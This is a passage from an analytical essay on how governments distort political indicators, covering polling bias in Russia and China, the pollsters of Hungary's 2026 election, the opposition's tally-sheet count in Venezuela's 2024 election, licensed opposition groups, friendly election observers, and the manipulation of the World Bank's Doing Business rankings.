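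The two researchers' claim that the method "solves the problem of preference falsification" is too confident in light of the later placebo results, because Castro's list also showed a gap of about ten points in 2015. But the gap in support for the war was especially large among people who got their news mainly from television, which an undercount that affected everyone equally wouldn't produce. Some Russians probably did overstate their support for the war, though how many is uncertain.

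Poll answers also depend heavily on what pollsters ask. In May 2026, 81% of Russians told ICAR, an institute based in Kyiv, that they would support ending the war as early as the next day, according to Meduza's *81% of Russians support ending the war as early as tomorrow* (2026). That was the highest share in four years. Only 9% wanted the war to continue until complete victory, down from 13%. The Kremlin doesn't control ICAR, but the institute isn't neutral, because it works in the country Russia invaded.

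This is consistent with the earlier result. A person can support the army and want the fighting to stop, and it's safer to tell a stranger that you would welcome peace than that you condemn the army. People who want peace may also reject some terms. Riddle's *Russians want peace but on their own terms* describes how University of Helsinki researchers studied this in the summer of 2025 by asking Russians to evaluate hypothetical peace agreements with varying conditions.

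In *Russian Society and the War*, Greene and Robertson interpret the loyalty shown in polls as collective avoidance of the subject rather than conviction. If they are right, many respondents have no firm private opinion for a list experiment to uncover.

### People who refuse to answer

A list experiment can't reveal the views of people who refuse to take part in a survey. Others agree to an interview but skip the sensitive questions. Truex and Xiaoxiao Shen studied this second group in *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2021). In many autocracies, people skipped questions about the regime no more often than people in democracies did, which suggests that such questions may not frighten people in those autocracies much. China was an exception, and Truex estimates that about 10% of citizens there are uncomfortable revealing their attitudes to the regime in a survey.

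In China, older people, women, the less educated and people registered as rural residents skip such questions more often. Some may be afraid, and others may not understand the question. Li and his co-authors find in earlier research that better-off people tend to give false answers, while poorer people tend not to answer. Analysts who leave out people who didn't answer therefore lose some of those with the most to complain about. Truex has never seen a survey that adequately represented Tibetans or Uyghurs, and weighting can't restore groups that are missing altogether.

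In Russia, more than half the people Levada contacted for the June 2022 survey declined to take part. Of the 43% who did, 84% supported Putin. If the others held the same views, so did 84% of everyone. If only half of them supported him, the true figure was 65%:

0.43 × 84 + 0.57 × 50 ≈ 65

If Putin's critics became more likely to refuse interviews, it could look as if his support had grown. In June 2021, 54 of every 100 people contacted took part, of whom 37 (69%) supported Putin and 17 did not. A year later the numbers were 36 and 7. If ten of those 17 had started refusing interviews, his rating would have risen from 69% to 84% without anyone changing their mind. There is no direct evidence that this happened, and low participation doesn't automatically produce a high rating. In November 2020 only 45% took part, yet his rating was 63%.

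Riddle's *Domestic war sentiment and political resilience* goes further and argues that Russian war polls measure "a phantom", because the few people willing to respond give the answer expected of them. Putin's ratings fell in early 2026 although the expected answer had not changed, which counts against this claim. But Riddle is right that interviews with willing respondents cannot show what other people think. Readers need to know the share of people who refused in order to interpret an approval rating, and pollsters who don't publish it leave out necessary information.

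## Elections as a check: Hungary in 2026 and Venezuela in 2024

A secret ballot can reach people whom no list experiment can, because some people who refuse to talk to pollsters still vote. The result also covers every voter instead of a sample. When the count is honest, an election is the best independent benchmark for political polls, although it happens only once every few years and measures only which party or candidate people chose. It can show that a pollster exaggerated support for the government, but not how many people were afraid to criticise it.

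Hungary's April 2026 election tested two groups of pollsters who had disagreed for more than a year. In Venezuela in July 2024, the government announced a result it never documented, and the opposition reconstructed the count from paper records.

### Hungary's two groups of pollsters

By 2026, Viktor Orbán and his party, Fidesz, had governed Hungary for 16 years. Their main challenger was Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, which had won 30% of the vote in its first election, the European Parliament election of June 2024. By the end of 2024, pollsters close to the government were reporting a Fidesz lead, while most others had Tisza ahead.

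Several of the pro-government pollsters received part of their income from public funds. Századvég, a think tank that advised Fidesz on strategy, received at least 65 billion forints (about €180 million) from the government through classified decisions. The Centre for Fundamental Rights (Alapjogokért Központ) received large sums through state foundations, according to Libertad Digital, a Spanish news site that describes such institutes' work as propaganda to mobilise voters. The Nézőpont Institute had also received government funding, but its head, Ágoston Sámuel Mráz, said in a Magyar Nemzet interview (*Mráz Ágoston Sámuel*, 2026) that it had held no government contracts in recent years.

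The best-known pollsters on the other side were Medián, run by Endre Hann, and the 21 Research Centre (21 Kutatóközpont), run by Dániel Róna. The government did not control either of them, but they had political ties too. Medián's owner had once belonged to a liberal party, and a founder of the 21 Research Centre had advised opposition mayors.

The government's allies attacked pollsters during the campaign. In August 2025 the head of the Sovereignty Protection Office, a state body, accused five pollsters that showed Tisza ahead of carrying out "foreign assignments". In January 2026 the state news site hirado.hu discussed which crimes a pollster might commit by publishing false results. It suggested defamation and, if the pollster deliberately misled voters with false data or a provably faulty method, election fraud, which can bring up to three years in prison. It cited Trump's lawsuit against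 the pollster Ann Selzer as a foreign example.

In February, after Medián reported a 20-point Tisza lead, the pro-government commentator Dániel Deák obtained some tables of its raw data and accused the pollster of forgery. The raw data were poor evidence of forgery, because pollsters routinely weight their samples to match the population, which makes the published figures differ from the raw ones. Orbán mocked Hann personally, as Haszán (2026) recounts on the news site 444.

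Voters' trust in pollsters also followed party lines. In a survey by the firm Europion, published two days before the election, 41% of Tisza voters but only 16% of government supporters trusted Medián, according to Qubit's *Hann Endre*. An unfavourable poll from Medián was therefore unlikely to persuade government supporters, whom the government's pollsters were reassuring.

### The last polls and the result

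Hungary had no exit polls on 12 April. Reuters' *Hungary's opposition leader 'optimistic' after final opinion polls put his party in* (2026) reported that Medián and the 21 Research Centre had interviewed people in the final days before the election and published their figures once voting ended. Nézőpont had published its last national poll about three weeks before the election.

| Pollster | Interviews | Fidesz | Tisza | Tisza's lead | Error in the lead |
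|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Századvég | December 2024 | 42% | 34% | −8 | Too old to compare |
| Nézőpont | 23–24 March 2026 | 46% | 40% | −6 | 25 points |
| Centre for Fundamental Rights | 9–11 April 2026 | 44.5% | 42% | −2.5 | 22 points |
| 21 Research Centre | 8–11 April 2026 | 38% | 55% | 17 | 2 points |
| Medián | 7–11 April 2026 | 37.9% | 55.5% | 17.6 | 2 points |
| Result | 12 April 2026 | 36.3% | 55.8% | 19.4 | – |

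Századvég's last figures in the public lists of polls date from 16 months before the election, too early to check against the result. The Centre for Fundamental Rights is a better comparison because it interviewed people on the same days as Medián. With samples of about 1,000, errors of 22 and 25 points are too large to be due to chance.

Medián and the 21 Research Centre reached almost the same figures by different methods. Medián interviewed people by phone, and in the weeks before the election it used three call centres, partly because critics had questioned the honesty of some. It also asked people how they had voted in 2022, to check whether their answers were believable. The 21 Research Centre sent text messages inviting people to an online questionnaire, and phoned only those over 65. If many Hungarians had been hiding their views from interviewers, the two sets of figures should have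 differed more.

Medián's one important mistake was to expect the far-right party Mi Hazánk to fall short of the 5% needed to enter parliament. The party won nearly 6%. The independent pollsters showed no sign of exaggerating the opposition's strength at the end of the campaign, since all eight that polled in April understated Tisza's lead, by between 2 and 10 points.

The independent pollsters did much worse in April 2022, when Fidesz beat a united opposition by 16 points among voters in Hungary. Medián's last poll had put Fidesz's lead at 8 points, Závecz Research's had put it at 4, and Publicus had found a tie. The state news site used misses like these to discredit "left-wing" pollsters, but Nézőpont and Századvég, which the government favoured, had done no better. Each gave Fidesz a lead of about 5 points, which was about 11 too low. One good result in 2026 doesn't make the independent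 pollsters reliable in general, and the 2022 result gave Nézőpont a legitimate reason to suspect that polls miss Fidesz voters.

An election also tests only a pollster's final figures. The Centre for Fundamental Rights had Fidesz at 50% in late March and at 44.5% in its final poll, which Gondola's *Alapjogokért Központ friss mérése* (2026) presented as another Fidesz lead. The drop may reflect a real change of opinion, but a pollster that wants to please its sponsor and keep its reputation has an incentive to publish flattering figures for months and more accurate ones in the last week. Comparing rival polls from the same weeks throughout a campaign is a stricter test.

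### What Nézőpont admitted

Nézőpont conceded the day after the election that its rivals had described reality better. It had forecast Fidesz victories in 66 of the 106 single-member districts, 44 of them almost certain, but Fidesz won only 10. According to the daily Népszava, Nézőpont blamed the error on Tisza's success in mobilising supporters and on weakly committed Fidesz voters staying at home. It also said that its last published Fidesz lead no longer looked realistic, though the final weeks of the campaign could have changed people's minds.

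The institute promised to review its methods. In September it announced that it would no longer "primarily" publish party preferences and would instead produce deeper analyses with more detail about how it had collected the data. The summary above Tóth-Szenesi's (2026) report on 444 overstated this change, saying that Nézőpont would never publish party preferences again. Mráz said days later that the institute would still comment on them but would drop the regular bulletins about parties gaining or losing a point.

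Mráz confirmed to Magyar Nemzet that Nézőpont had carried out a survey in which Tisza led, and had not published it. He apologised to right-wing voters who felt misled, and said that in the last days of the campaign the institute had not believed its own data. He said the right had enormous expectations of good news, and thought that he and his colleagues might have become prisoners of them. Even the forecast of 66 districts had brought angry complaints from Fidesz politicians who were forecast to lose. He said that if Nézőpont had published a Tisza lead two weeks before the vote, the right would have been furious and would have doubted the result.

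According to Haszán, Hann replied that Mráz had publicly admitted to lying in the campaign. The two had clashed in a public debate in March, when Hann called Mráz the first pollster to become a propagandist and Mráz claimed that Medián's methods were worse than his own.

### Turnout, wishful thinking or deception

Mráz first points to a sudden change of mood. He says Nézőpont measured a six-point Fidesz lead in mid-March, but the same kind of survey soon showed a real chance of a change of government. Róna gives this some support. He thinks the second half of March was very strong for Tisza and that many people decided after the rallies of 15 March, a national holiday.

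A late swing can't explain why pollsters disagreed before it. On 16–17 March Nézőpont found Fidesz six points ahead, and between 17 and 20 March Medián found Tisza 23 points ahead. The 21 Research Centre already had Tisza 16 points ahead at the start of February. Haszán makes the same objection to Mráz's account. HVG's *Egy kutatás megmutatta, hogy valójában mikor roppant össze a Fidesz* (2026) describes research that also found Fidesz's support did not break in 2026, although a party in long decline can still lose voters suddenly at the end.

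Mráz considers his turnout estimate his biggest professional error. Nézőpont underestimated how many young Tisza supporters would vote and overestimated the turnout of less educated Fidesz supporters who, it believed, were hiding from pollsters. He argues that phone samples contain too many office workers, who lean towards Tisza, and too few manual workers. In early April more than 90% of respondents might say they would vote, ten points above the real turnout, and 10–15% would not name a party. Honest pollsters can disagree about how to treat such answers.

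A rough calculation shows how far these assumptions would have to go. In Medián's five surveys from late February and March, 48% of all adults supported Tisza and 30% supported Fidesz, according to Népszava's *Biztos Tisza-kétharmadot mér a Medián, 138-143 mandátumra is számíthatnak Magyar Péterék*. Nézőpont's result of 46% to 40% means 115 Fidesz votes for every 100 Tisza votes. To get that from Medián's figures, every Fidesz supporter would have to vote, and only 54% of Tisza's:

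30 ÷ (48 × 0.54) ≈ 1.16

No pollster expected anything like this in an election with record turnout. Another 15% of Medián's respondents gave no answer or did not intend to vote. Even if all of them had been Fidesz voters, Tisza would still have led by 48 to 45. Nézőpont's sample may have contained more Fidesz supporters than Medián's, but in that case both its sample and its turnout model were wrong.

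The polling error of 2022 also justified only part of the correction. If Nézőpont had assumed that polls were again understating Fidesz's margin by 11 points, Medián's 23-point Tisza lead would have shrunk to 12. The Republikon Institute, which polled in the same week as Nézőpont's last survey, gave Tisza a 9-point lead, and the same adjustment would have turned that into a 2-point Fidesz lead. A cautious pollster could therefore have called the race open, but would have needed further assumptions in Fidesz's favour to give it a 6-point lead.

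Wishful thinking could have influenced Mráz's institute. Analysts who expect one side to win tend to accept data that agree with them and re-examine data that don't. Mráz describes this pattern when he says that his institute doubted the surveys in which opinion was shifting. It had also assumed that Tisza's support had a ceiling, because Magyar was less popular than his party. Both beliefs were defensible, but both favoured the party that expected good news.

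Nézőpont also put Tisza at exactly 40% in all five of its national polls in 2026. Even if real support had never changed, five separate samples of 1,000 people would round to the same whole number only about once in 500 tries. But Publicus, on the other political side, gave Tisza 48% four times in a row, so this steadiness is weak evidence of fraud. It suggests that the published numbers depended heavily on a model, which can keep an estimate constant while the raw answers change.

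The strongest evidence of deception is the survey that Nézőpont did not publish. Mráz did not give its exact date, but his remark about publishing a Tisza lead two weeks before the election suggests that he had the survey by the end of March. The forecast of 66 Fidesz districts appeared at the beginning of April. If that order is right, Nézőpont told the public to expect a Fidesz victory while it had data showing Tisza ahead. An honest forecaster could reasonably have doubted a surprising survey, but would have mentioned it or at least widened the range of possible outcomes.

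Hann's word "lied" fits this silence better than it fits the earlier polls. Nobody has produced raw data or an instruction showing that Nézőpont invented a figure, and the Hungarian Sociological Association left open whether the cause was serious professional error or manipulation. Publishing the March data would help settle this. But what Mráz concedes Nézőpont did is enough to make the indicator misleading, just as VTsIOM's was when it published only the more flattering of its two ratings of Putin.

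### How Venezuela's opposition collected its own count

In Hungary everyone used the official count to judge the pollsters, but in Venezuela's presidential election of 28 July 2024 the count itself needed checking. Allies of President Nicolás Maduro controlled the National Electoral Council, which ran the election. Maduro faced Edmundo González, a former diplomat who stood in for the opposition's leader, María Corina Machado, after the authorities barred her from running.

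The voting system nevertheless produced records that the council could not easily take back. Venezuelans vote on about 30,000 machines, each at its own table in a polling station.

1. The voter chooses a candidate on the screen. The machine prints a paper receipt, which she checks and drops into a box.
2. When voting ends, the machine prints a tally sheet with the number of votes for each candidate at that table. It also prints a code that a scanner can read and that contains the same numbers.
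3. Poll workers and the parties' witnesses sign the sheet.
4. The machine sends its result to the council in the capital, Caracas, and prints copies of the sheet for the witnesses.

Someone at the council can change a national total by typing in a different number, but to hide the change, they would also have to alter thousands of signed sheets that witnesses from rival parties have already taken home.

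The opposition had prepared for this by recruiting witnesses across the country and organizing volunteers to collect, scan and upload the witnesses' copies of the tally sheets. Officials at some polling stations refused to hand over the sheets or made witnesses leave, so the collection was never complete. Within days the opposition had posted images of more than 80% of the sheets on a public website, where voters could look up their own table. The share eventually reached about 85%.

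| | Electoral council | Opposition's count |
|---|---|---|
| Maduro | 6,408,844 votes (51.95%) | 3,385,155 votes (30.46%) |
| González | 5,326,104 votes (43.18%) | 7,443,584 votes (67.05%) |
| Share of tally sheets covered | 97%, according to the council | About 85% |
| Results for each table | Never published | Published, with images |

The missing sheets hold too few votes to explain the difference between these two results. The opposition's sheets contain about 11.1 million votes, so the remaining 15% of tables should hold about 1.9 million. If Maduro had won every one of those votes, he would have reached 5.3 million, still 2.1 million behind González. The published sheets also contain 2.1 million more votes for González than the council gave him nationwide, so either a large share of the sheets is false or the official result is.

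### The checks and the government's objections

The Associated Press used software to read the codes on nearly 24,000 of the tally sheet images, which covered 79% of the voting machines. The sheets showed 6.89 million votes for González and 3.13 million for Maduro. This confirmed that the opposition had added up its sheets correctly, but it didn't prove that the sheets were genuine, because a forger could have printed matching codes.

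A panel of United Nations experts, whom the electoral authorities had invited, examined a sample of the sheets and found the security features of the originals on all of them. The Carter Center, an American organisation that had observed the election, concluded that the sheets were authentic. One of its officials showed paper originals to the Organization of American States that October.

Two estimates did not depend on the opposition's full collection of tally sheets. An exit poll by the American firm Edison Research gave González 65% and Maduro 31%. Researchers estimated 66% and 31% from tally sheets at a random sample of polling stations. The sample is stronger evidence, because people leaving a polling station may refuse to answer or hide how they voted. But volunteers had to photograph the sampled sheets, so this estimate was not wholly separate from the opposition's effort.

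The government called the published sheets forgeries. Jorge Rodríguez, the president of the National Assembly, pointed to images with missing signatures or incomplete details about witnesses. Some sheets probably had such defects, as expected when tens of thousands of tired people fill in forms at night. A missing signature reduces confidence in that sheet, but it doesn't show that someone altered the votes on it.

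Maduro's party had a much better way to prove forgery. Its witnesses at the polling tables were also entitled to copies of the tally sheets. The government could have published its own copy beside each sheet it disputed to show every difference. Maduro said his party was ready to present all its sheets, but the public never saw them. The electoral council had published results for each table after earlier elections, but it did not do so in 2024.

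The council blamed a cyberattack for delays in transmitting results, but the Carter Center said it had seen no evidence of one. Even a real attack on transmission couldn't have changed the sheets the machines had already printed, and it would have been a reason to publish them.

In August the Supreme Tribunal of Justice, whose judges were loyal to the government, announced that it had examined the electoral material and confirmed Maduro's victory. It did not release the material either. Neither its ruling nor the praise from foreign observers friendly to the government gave outsiders anything to compare with the tally sheets.

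The vote counts in the council's first announcement also seem to have been worked out from percentages. With 80% of the tally sheets counted, the council gave Maduro 5,150,092 votes, González 4,445,978 and the other candidates together 462,704. Those are the whole numbers closest to exactly 51.2%, 44.2% and 4.6% of the total. Real vote counts would match exact one-decimal percentages this closely about once in 100 million elections. An official who knew only the total and the rounded shares might have calculated the counts innocently, so the match shows only that they didn't come straight from adding up votes. The evidence about who won comes from the tally sheets.

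### After the two counts

The evidence in Venezuela was stronger than in most disputes over an indicator, because it covered the great majority of voting tables and anyone could inspect it, but it did not change the declared result. At least 23 people died in the protests that followed, and the authorities arrested about 2,000. A court issued a warrant for González, who fled to Spain in September. Maduro began a new term on 10 January 2025. A year later American forces captured him, and the presidency passed to his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, instead of González, who had the most votes on the sheets.

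In Hungary, pollsters had told Orbán's supporters that he would win, but the official count proved the pollsters wrong, and Magyar took power with a two-thirds majority in parliament. The electoral authorities published the result and the institutions acted on it, so Hungarians did not need to collect their own evidence. An independent benchmark can prove an indicator false in either kind of country, but whether the proof has any effect depends on who controls the courts, the army and the electoral authority.

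The Venezuelan tally sheets still denied Maduro a credible claim to have won, and many governments refused to recognise his victory. Historians can also use the sheets as a record, whereas they will have no PORI surveys of Hong Kong from after 2025. But citizens who hope to use a benchmark to correct their rulers have to protect those institutions as well as the count.

Hungary's new government now has flattering polls of its own. Népszava's *Závecz* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Závecz Research put Tisza at 74% and Fidesz at 19% among decided voters who were certain to vote. Hann and Tibor Závecz called such a rise after an election unprecedented. Much of it may be real, since Fidesz had lost power and Magyar's government was popular. But some former Fidesz voters may also have become less willing to answer pollsters or to admit whom they supported.

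The pollsters who report these figures earned some trust in April, but Závecz missed Fidesz's lead by 12 points in 2022. The next parliamentary election is due in 2030, and until then the best check on these pollsters is a rival who asks the same questions in the same weeks. But Nézőpont, which had the most reason to look for errors in the new government's favour, has given up its regular party ratings. Hermann Binkert, the head of the German polling firm INSA, has announced that the firm will start work in Hungary, and Mráz hopes to cooperate with it.

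## Parties, civic groups and election observers that only look independent

A second pollster can check the first only if the government does not control both. Opposition parties, civic groups and election observers must also be independent of the government to act as a check on it. People often judge how free a country is by counting such groups, so a government that would score badly can create some of its own. Astroturfed pluralism consists of parties, groups or media that look independent but are run or licensed by the power they seem to check.

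Suppose ten civic groups in a country criticise the government. The government closes four of them and founds nine others, so the number of groups rises to fifteen while the number of critics falls to six. All fifteen groups have offices, staff and members, and a researcher who counts them carefully will get the right number. But she will be mistaken if she treats that number as a sign that people are free to organise against those in power. To avoid this mistake, she would have to find out who pays for each group and whether it has ever opposed the government on something the government cared about, which takes much longer than counting and requires judgement.

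### Licensed parties and government-organised groups

East Germany's parliament had five parties. Four accepted the leadership of the fifth, the communist Socialist Unity Party, and all five stood on a single list that fixed each party's share of the seats before the election. The Soviet occupation authorities had approved one of the four, the National Democratic Party, in 1948 to attract former soldiers and former Nazi party members. China still has eight small parties, all of which accept the Communist Party's leadership.

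Russia allows more competition, which makes it harder to recognise the parties that only look independent. Sergei Mironov, who led the party A Just Russia for years, ran for president against Putin in 2004 while saying that he wanted Putin to win. After protests over the 2011 parliamentary election, Russia cut the number of members a party needs from 40,000 to 500, and the number of registered parties rose from seven to more than seventy in about two years. At the next parliamentary election, in 2016, the same four parties as before won all the party-list seats. One newcomer, Communists of Russia, had a name close enough to the Communist Party's for some of that party's supporters to vote for it by mistake. Easier registration is a real freedom, and some of the new parties were sincere, but competition did not obviously increase.

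Governments also organise civic groups that look independent, known as government-organised non-governmental organisations, or GONGOs. The All-China Women's Federation has consultative status at the United Nations as an NGO, but its own charter places it under the leadership of the Communist Party. It may well do useful work for Chinese women, but its existence is not evidence that they can organise against their government.

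### The tsarist police and their trade unions

A tame party mostly has to exist and keep quiet. With manufactured dissent, the authority goes further and creates or steers an opposition to absorb, discredit or imitate genuine opposition. The tsarist police tried this with Russian workers between 1901 and 1903.

In 1901 the Moscow secret police, headed by Sergei Zubatov, began to sponsor workers' societies, which offered lectures, mutual aid and help in disputes with employers. Zubatov thought most workers wanted better pay and shorter hours and had little interest in overthrowing the tsar, but listened to revolutionaries because nobody else took their side. In February 1902 about 50,000 workers marched to the Kremlin to lay a wreath at the monument to Alexander II, who had freed the serfs. In Minsk, a similar organisation drew members away from the Bund, the Jewish socialist party.

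The police had to let the societies win some concessions in order to attract workers. Factory owners complained to the finance ministry that the police were backing strikers. In July 1903, one of Zubatov's organisers in Odessa helped lead a strike that spread and shut down the whole city, part of a wave of strikes across southern Russia. The interior minister dismissed Zubatov that August and banished him from the capital.

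Georgy Gapon, a priest who had worked with Zubatov, founded a workers' assembly in St Petersburg with police approval. In January 1905 he led its members to the Winter Palace with a petition. Troops shot more than a hundred of them dead, and a revolution followed.

A count of workers' organisations in Moscow in 1902 would have overstated how free workers were to organise. But the members and their grievances were genuine, which created a risk for the police. A fake opposition needs real members to convince anyone, and those members may start to act on what they want.

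Russia's tolerated parties have caused the Kremlin similar but milder trouble. Before Moscow's 2019 city election, Alexei Navalny, whose allies could not get on the ballot, urged people to vote for whichever candidate was most likely to beat the government's. That candidate was often a Communist, and candidates from outside the government's camp won 20 of the 45 seats.

### Election observers who praise bad elections

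Governments can also invite friendly election observers from abroad. International observers became common in the 1990s, when most belonged to organisations that would report fraud if they found it. In the early 2000s, protesters in Georgia and Ukraine brought down governments after observers had condemned the countries' elections. Russia and its allies responded by promoting their own observers. Political scientists call these low-quality or "zombie" monitors because they are neither willing nor able to report fraud.

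After Azerbaijan's 2020 parliamentary election, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) concluded in a 42-page report that restrictive laws and the political environment had prevented genuine competition. The Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a group of former Soviet republics, issued a ten-page report that called the election "competitive, open, free". *Competing Verdicts* (Morrison, Savun and colleagues, 2023) reports that Azerbaijan invited only a few Western organisations to observe its elections in 1998 and 2000, but was hosting more than 20 groups by 2013.

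Nobody keeps an official list of bad observers, so political scientists applied two tests to the 141 organisations they found at 1,067 national elections between 2000 and 2020. A group failed the first test if it had not signed the Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation, a 2005 code of conduct. It failed the second if more than half of its final reports were missing or shorter than three pages. Reports by reputable observers averaged 43 pages. Of the 141 groups, 107 had not signed the declaration, 113 failed the report test, and 99 failed both.

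These tests are rough. The Economic Community of West African States says it writes detailed reports, but its member governments usually stop it from publishing them. The tests would also be easy to pass if governments began to care about them, because any observer group can sign a declaration and pad a report, and the CIS report on Azerbaijan was already long enough to pass.

Outside the long-established rich democracies, observers classed as low-quality by the signature test attended about 23% of elections in 2000 and 39% in 2020. *Blaming the Refs* (Özkaraca and Pratt, 2026) notes that this was roughly as many elections as reputable observers attended. A country's ties with Russia predicted the presence of low-quality observers better than its level of democracy did. Other things equal, a country that exported nothing to Russia had a 42% chance of hosting them, compared with 60% for a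 country that sent a quarter of its exports there. Their presence is therefore weak evidence that the host intends to cheat. Democratic South Africa has hosted the same regional observers as Zimbabwe, partly because both countries belong to the organisation that sends them.

The practice is still developing, and some fake observation missions now include foreign election officials, who are more convincing witnesses than an unknown group. *When Election Officials Become Fake Observers*, by EPDE, a network that monitors elections in Europe, documents officials who took part in such missions in Russia, Azerbaijan, Belarus and Georgia in 2024 and 2025. A conference in Moscow in April 2026 brought together more than 150 participants from 60 countries, according to its organisers.

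### What friendly observers do to public belief

The political scientists Debre and Morgenbesser argue that governments use observers that only look independent to persuade their own citizens that an election was honest and that the winners have a right to rule. This could work because few people can tell observer groups apart, and some distrust Western ones. EGAP's *Election Observers and Perceptions of Electoral Credibility* describes a survey experiment with 1,107 respondents in Tunisia that varied who had observed the election. Observers from the Arab League, most of whose members are autocracies, raised the election's credibility more than observers from the United States or the European Union.

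Morrison and her co-authors tested what happens when observers contradict each other, using data from 1990 to 2012 on 115 countries that were not liberal democracies. Their model predicts about 12 protests, riots or similar events after an election that every observer mission criticised, and fewer than two when the missions disagreed. Governments that invite many observers may differ in other ways from those that don't, but the result held when the researchers compared similar elections and accounted for media censorship.

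They also ran an experiment in Turkey in December 2022. The 583 respondents read about an imaginary future election observed by two organisations, the OSCE and the Organization of Turkic States. Some read that both had condemned it, and others that one had condemned it and the other had approved it. Those who read about a disagreement thought the election was fairer and were less willing to support protests. Only 14% of the sample supported the governing party, far below its share of the vote in real elections, so the sample was unrepresentative. But opposition supporters are the people a government needs to deter from protesting.

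The experiment measures the effect of disagreement between observers, which is slightly different from the effect of a zombie monitor. Morrison and colleagues chose at random which organisation approved of the election, so in some versions the OSCE, a reputable observer, was the one that praised it.

Özkaraca and Pratt tested whether praise from a low-quality election observer changes citizens' views of an election, and found no overall effect. In early 2026 they asked about 1,000 Kenyans to imagine a disputed presidential election in 2032. A critical report from the African Union or the European Union lowered respondents' rating of the election by about two points on a scale from 0 to 10. When the imagined government then cited praise from the East African Community, the average rating did not recover. The president's supporters became more confident in the election and his opponents less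 so, and the two effects cancelled out.

This seems to contradict the Turkish result. The results may differ because the Turkish respondents simply read that the observers disagreed, whereas the Kenyans heard about the praise from a president defending his own victory. Opponents who distrust him may become more suspicious when he cites the observers.

Foreigners may be easier to sway. Özkaraca and Pratt put 205 current and former American foreign policy officials through a simulated meeting about the same election. The critical report lowered their confidence by 25 points out of 100. Praise from the East African Community restored about eight points, roughly as much as the government recovered by attacking the critics' credibility. If the praise made no difference, an effect that large would still appear by chance about one time in eleven, and only about 2% of the officials they contacted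 took part. The result is tentative, but a plausible explanation is that officials far from Kenya have little other information and don't want to cut aid over an election that may have been fair.

### How World Bank staff changed the Doing Business rankings

The World Bank had a much better reputation than the zombie monitors, which are fairly open about whose side they are on. Until 2021, its *Doing Business* report was one of the world's most influential country rankings. It scored countries on how easy their rules made it to start a company, borrow money, pay taxes and so on. The governments being ranked also own the Bank, and some paid the Bank for advice on how to improve.

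The World Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate irregularities in two editions of its *Doing Business* report. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) describes changes to the scores of four countries.

| Country | Edition | What staff changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2018 | Data on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes | Rose from 85th in the draft to 78th, its rank the year before |
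| Saudi Arabia | 2020 | Data on lenders' rights and on the time needed to comply with a new sales tax | Overtook Jordan as the most improved country |
| United Arab Emirates | 2020 | The same tax item, to match Saudi Arabia | No change in rank |
| Azerbaijan | 2020 | Left out three reforms that the team had confirmed | Lost nearly two points and its place among the most improved |

In 2017 the World Bank was asking its member states for more capital, and Chinese officials had complained for months that China's ranking ignored their reforms. When the draft ranking put China 85th, aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked what would happen if the team added Hong Kong's data, which would have moved China to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, rejected that idea for political reasons and asked for another. The team considered using only the better of Beijing's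 and Shanghai's scores, but the same rule would have lifted other countries too.

A few managers then looked for items open to some "reasonable question", so that they could defend a change. For example, experts disagreed about the effect of one Chinese law on lending, so the managers gave China more points for it. Three such changes together added less than a point to China's score, but this moved it up seven places because many countries had nearly the same score.

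An outsider would have had trouble detecting this from the published report, because each change was small and arguable on its own. The evidence of distortion is that managers knew the ranking they wanted before they searched for reasons. In Argentina, by contrast, anyone could see from a shopping receipt that something was wrong.

Saudi Arabia had bought a large amount of advice from the Bank. Simeon Djankov, a founder of the report who oversaw the 2020 edition, had predicted in a speech there that the country's results would improve. Machen and colleagues think both facts may have influenced him. In Azerbaijan's case, they believe he did not trust the government, so distortion can also hurt a country suspected of cheating. Staff told Machen and colleagues that they had complied because they feared for their jobs. For some on short contracts, losing the job could also have meant losing the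 right to stay in the United States.

The people Machen and his colleagues blamed disputed much of this. Kim said his aides might have mistaken his wish to know China's rank for a wish to improve it, and the investigators found no proof that he had ordered any change. Djankov said that he did not help revise the 2018 report, that he did not remember an email in which he approved the changes, and that it was correct to leave out Azerbaijan's reforms. Georgieva, who by then led the IMF, denied having asked Djankov to get involved. The blog post *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings* quotes her statement that she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" about her role. The IMF's board reviewed the matter, decided that the evidence did not conclusively show she had acted improperly, and kept her in office.

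The investigators explicitly did not accuse China's officials of misconduct, since governments often complained about their rankings. If they are right, an organisation can distort its own indicator when it needs a favour, even if outsiders do nothing more than complain.

The World Bank paused the Doing Business rankings in 2020 and ended them in September 2021 after receiving the findings, as Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities* reported. Machen and colleagues had recommended less drastic changes, including regular outside audits and releasing the underlying data so that other researchers could check the scores.

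### Counting facts or asking experts

People who compile indices of democracy face the same choice between countable facts and judgements that few can check. The Freedom House and V-Dem indices rely at least partly on experts and show a global decline in democracy over many years. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng instead used measures that require little judgement, such as how well governments do in elections, and found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade.

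They offer two explanations. Experts may have become gloomier, perhaps because they read so many articles about the death of democracy, and now give lower scores for the same conduct. Or rulers may have turned to subtler methods. V-Dem's researchers defend the expert scores and say the answer depends on what one means by democracy. A ruler can pack the courts and have friends buy up the newspapers without touching the election, and what he has done won't show up in a count of election results.

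Both explanations predict stable counts and falling scores, so observing that pattern doesn't show which is right. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* concedes that the world may be becoming less democratic only in ways that take judgement to see, but argues that the evidence does not yet justify saying so. The disagreement is about the global average. Little and Meng write in a reply to their critics, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), that everyone in the debate accepts that some countries are becoming less democratic.

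*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024) uses observable facts to predict experts' scores in three well-known democracy indices. The predicted scores also decline, but later and less steeply than some of the published ones, and Freedom House's scores fit the recent facts worst. So experts' pessimism probably doesn't explain the whole decline. The part that the facts don't predict could be due either to expert bias or to subversion that nobody has found a way to count.

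Expert bias is a different problem from gaming, because an expert who is too gloomy makes an honest error that benefits no ruler. The evidence suggests that expert ratings are harder to game than most simple counts. A government can easily add parties, civic groups and observers, as Russia did, and it can also fake results that look harder to fake. A database that used Venezuela's official 2024 election result would record a fairly close race. In 2008 Putin obeyed the constitution's limit on consecutive terms and handed the presidency to Dmitry Medvedev, but he became prime minister and took the presidency back four years later. An expert who follows the country concerned is unlikely to treat either event as evidence of democracy.

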